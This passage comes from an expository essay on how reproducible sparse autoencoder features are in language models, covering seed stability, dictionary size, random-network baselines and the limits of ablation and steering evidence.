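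There is still a reason to accept lower values for neural networks, because vectors with more coordinates match less closely by chance. Two columns of random numbers for 24 tests typically have a congruence of about 0.2 in absolute value, and searching for the best match among several factors raises it further. Korth and Tucker (1975) simulated such matches in *The Distribution of Chance Congruence Coefficients from Simulated Data*. For two random vectors with 768 coordinates, the typical value is only about 0.04. A cosine of 0.7 is therefore excellent evidence that two latents are related, but weak evidence that they are the same feature.

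Researchers chose the threshold of 0.7 largely by looking at their data. Paulo and Belrose found that the similarities formed two groups, one high and one low, and 0.7 separates them. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B, after exploratory analysis. Raising the threshold to the 0.95 used by psychologists could only reduce the proportion of shared latents or leave it unchanged.

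### Ninety-six seeds

Comparing two autoencoders can't show whether an unmatched latent is rare or unique. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active at a time. For each latent in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 had a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the others and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

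On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Paulo and Belrose's figure was 42%, but they used a different network and layer. The 75% also came from a criterion that was easier to meet, because it compared only decoder directions and let several latents match the same one. About half of the latents were stable and 8–10% were unstable. With more training, the unstable share fell, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

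Stable and unstable latents tended to represent different things. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model write an explanation for each latent. Among explanations that predicted activity well, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of those for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of those for unstable latents and 32% of those for stable ones. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 correctly classified latents as stable or unstable 88% of the time.

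Stability also depended on how the autoencoder enforced sparsity:

| Design | Average active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The symmetry described above may be one reason L1 autoencoders were more stable than TopK ones. If an autoencoder may use two latents, TopK treats the codes (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) equally, while an L1 penalty is 41% larger for the second. TopK selects which latents are active but puts less constraint on their relative activations. Consistent with this, TopK became less stable as the number of active latents rose. However, the L1 autoencoders had worse reconstructions, and they needed almost three times as many active latents to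 come close to TopK's 86.2% of explained variance.

### Stable subspaces

An unstable latent might be noise, or it might be one of many possible axes in a space that every run finds. Gerasimov and colleagues favor the second explanation. Unstable directions occupied fewer dimensions than an equal number of stable ones. Their effective rank was roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for the stable directions. The main subspace of one run's unstable directions also accounted for the unstable directions in other runs nearly as well as those runs' own subspaces did.

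Subspaces this large overlap a great deal even by chance. A random 500-dimensional subspace contains, on average, 65% of the squared length of any direction in a 768-dimensional space. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one run worked almost as well on the directions from another run, which is better evidence that unstable latents tend to lie in similar regions across runs.

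To test whether shared subspaces could cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues planted 100 features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty had generic directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each artificial activation was the sum of eight features. The autoencoders recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly in every run. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time and matched the planted directions poorly, although the space they spanned was more similar between runs than expected by chance.

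Rotation within the plane can't be the whole explanation. Four evenly spaced latents put every direction in a plane within 45° of one of them, so if each run had spread several latents around the plane, almost all of them would have had a match at 0.7. Some latents must have had components outside the plane, or the runs must have covered only parts of it.

The planted directions were also not indeterminate in the way that Gaussian factors are, because the data contained information about them that the autoencoders had not used. Gerasimov and colleagues took activations for which the autoencoder used exactly one unstable latent, subtracted the contributions of the stable latents, and clustered the remainders. The cluster centres partly recovered the planted directions. This isn't yet a practical method, because the researchers had to know how many directions to look for. They acknowledge that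 real unstable latents may have other causes.

### Plausible explanations from random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether good explanations are evidence that a network has learned anything. They trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and used an automatic pipeline to explain the latents. In many settings, both the explanations and the reconstructions scored about as well as those for trained transformers. This can happen because a random network still tends to produce similar activations when the same word occurs twice, so a latent can detect that word even though the network has learned nothing.

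Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment with a random version of GPT-2. The explanations again scored well, but the latents were mostly unstable. Autoencoders for the trained network had a large group of stable latents, and this difference held across a wide range of similarity thresholds. Retraining with a new seed can therefore reveal a problem that someone reading only the explanations would miss.

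A stable result can still be wrong, however, because every run could make the same mistake, as varimax does with factors that are present half the time. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that, on artificial data with known directions, agreement between runs correlated at 0.90 with how well the runs recovered the true directions. Their own method, which searches for the best sparse code for each activation instead of using one pass through an encoder, scored very well on both measures. On real networks, its runs agreed with each other more than those of six standard designs did on average, with a mean similarity of 0.84, but nobody knows the true directions there.

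### What happens when the dictionary grows

The number of latents affects the features, much as the number of factors affected the academic fields in Rohe and Zeng's analysis. Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and moved individual latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some transfers improved the reconstruction because they added information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. Others made it worse because the smaller autoencoder already represented the same information. Several of these duplicates resembled more than one latent in the smaller autoencoder, as a "blue square" latent would resemble separate latents for "blue" and "square".

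They then trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. It broke a latent for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Thurstone did something similar when he applied factor analysis to the correlated abilities he had found. But the second autoencoder also favours sparse sums by design, so there is no more reason to think its parts are elementary than the first one's latents. A network could have a genuine Einstein feature whose direction is similar to those of related concepts. The result is better evidence that the latents share structure than that Einstein is a compound.

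Leask and colleagues concluded that larger dictionaries are unlikely to lead to one complete set of elementary features. Peng and colleagues were more optimistic in October 2026. They argued that if elementary features exist, a small autoencoder should find the most common ones, and a larger one should keep them while adding rarer ones. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. In the 4,096-latent autoencoders, 73% of the directions for one model and 69% for the other had a match in every larger autoencoder, again at a threshold of 0.7.

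Even when trained on different collections of text, autoencoders shared 26–59% of their directions, while principal components shared at most 15% and usually about 1%. Principal components depend directly on how much the data varies in each direction, so their poor agreement suggests that the collections differed enough to move axes determined by variance alone.

Peng and colleagues also looked at latents that seem to disappear as the dictionary grows. A small autoencoder had a latent for words beginning with "a". Medium-sized ones replaced it with separate latents for "ab", "ap" and other beginnings, but the general latent returned in the largest. When the smaller autoencoders could use as many active latents as the largest, the medium-sized ones had the general latent too. Some of the splitting that Leask and colleagues saw as a sign of arbitrary units may therefore come from allowing too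 few active latents.

These results are compatible with the low overlap between seeds, because common features were the most likely to persist and a dictionary of 131,000 latents has room for many rare ones. But Peng and colleagues varied the size and the data rather than the seed alone, and they studied embeddings instead of the residual stream. We would expect persistence if elementary features exist, though common clusters of similar texts might also persist. The latents from Choi and colleagues' more stable method still changed with dictionary size. One latent for golden retrievers corresponded to six in a dictionary four times as large, for details such as fur, tails and muzzles.

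### Whether unstable features matter

Researchers have two main replies to the evidence of instability. One is that the stable latents matter most. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of latents from the reconstruction and passed the result back to GPT-2. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44%). Removing the stable latents still damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more.

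This is good evidence about ordinary text, but both measures are averages. A latent that is active only when a model is about to deceive someone would hardly affect them, however important it was. There is also a selection effect, because training pushes every run strongly toward directions that greatly improve the reconstruction.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new autoencoder with the latents that recurred most often. After brief training, the new autoencoder explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. But some of the chosen latents became less stable during training, which suggests that the less reproducible directions were useful for reconstruction.

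The other reply is that a decomposition can be useful without being unique. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the latents as a practical way to divide up activation space, and Leask and colleagues advise choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. This is reasonable for a researcher who wants to find a spurious pattern in a data set and can confirm it by other means. But Paulo and Belrose also describe a more ambitious hope of listing all of a model's features to verify, for example, that it will never lie. A list that changes with the seed can't support that conclusion, because it might omit a relevant feature.

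### What ablation and steering add

Thurstone couldn't raise a pupil's verbal ability to see how the test scores changed, but researchers can make the equivalent change in a network. In ablation, they remove a latent's contribution to the activation, and in steering, they add a multiple of its direction. Unlike a table of correlations, either method can show that the network's behavior depends on what they changed.

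Such an effect is easy to overinterpret. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an activation change that makes a model refuse more requests. This shows that the intervention affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that we have found *the* mechanism of refusal. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds that later parts of a network can partly compensate for an ablation. The measured effect then depends on the network's response as well as on what the missing part normally does.

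An effect along one direction also does little to distinguish it from its rotations. Let g be the gradient of some behavior, such as the probability of refusal, so that g points in the direction in which the behavior increases fastest. A small step of size α along a direction v of length one changes the behavior by about

α g·v = α‖g‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between v and g. A direction 45° away from g still has 71% of the greatest possible effect. Only directions exactly perpendicular to g have none, so successful steering rules out very few candidates.

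Measuring several behaviors narrows the choice of v. If a step along v changes refusal but not politeness, v must be perpendicular to the gradient for politeness, and in a plane only one line meets that condition. But the experimenter chose which behaviors to separate, just as Thurstone chose which measurements to take of his boxes, and a different choice of behaviors would give a different line.

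Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, consider all of a model's outputs at once. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the activation into changes in the outputs. If Jv₀ = 0, the steering vectors v and v + v₀ have the same effect on the outputs, so measuring the outputs cannot distinguish them. But J varies with the prompt, so this holds in general only if Jv₀ = 0 for every prompt.

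They tested the idea on two language models and five traits, such as formality and truthfulness. Adding a random perpendicular vector to a steering vector made little difference to the trait. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to g as well, so we would expect this even if v were special. They also compared steering vectors from two extraction methods. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54 but similar effects. If steering had been strong, vectors pointing in such different directions would probably have had opposite effects, so neither may have had much influence.

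The stronger evidence comes from autoencoders with random directions. On a causal editing test, Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders with fixed random directions scored between 0.57 and 0.62. Those whose directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points scored up to 0.78, matching or beating fully trained autoencoders. One likely reason is that an edit can change many latents together, and enough random directions can jointly produce almost any change in the activation, even if none of them means anything alone.

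Tests of single latents are more demanding, and most latents fail them. Jedryszek and Crook steered Pythia-70M with one latent at a time and had GPT-5.1 judge whether the text had moved towards the concept in the latent's explanation. Steering with latents from an ordinary TopK autoencoder worked in 6.3% of trials. Adding a penalty on the size of the weights raised the rate to 13.0%, and the share of working latents that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. The penalty also disabled about 90% of the latents. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit came from the smaller dictionary, but they did not test this separately.

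Changing two coordinates together could provide better evidence about the axes. Suppose that a behavior depends on two features as a(x) + b(y), so that the effect of each doesn't depend on the other. If we turn the axes by an angle θ and call the new coordinates s and t, the interaction between them is

∂²(a + b)/∂s∂t = ½ sin 2θ (b″(y) − a″(x)).

On the true axes, the interaction is zero everywhere. On axes turned by 45°, it is zero everywhere only if a″ and b″ are the same constant. The behavior then curves equally in all directions and has no preferred axes, like a round Gaussian cloud. An experimenter could therefore look for the axes along which two changes have independent effects. This test assumes that the features act independently. For example, "two days from" and "Monday" jointly determine an answer, so they would interact even on the correct axes.
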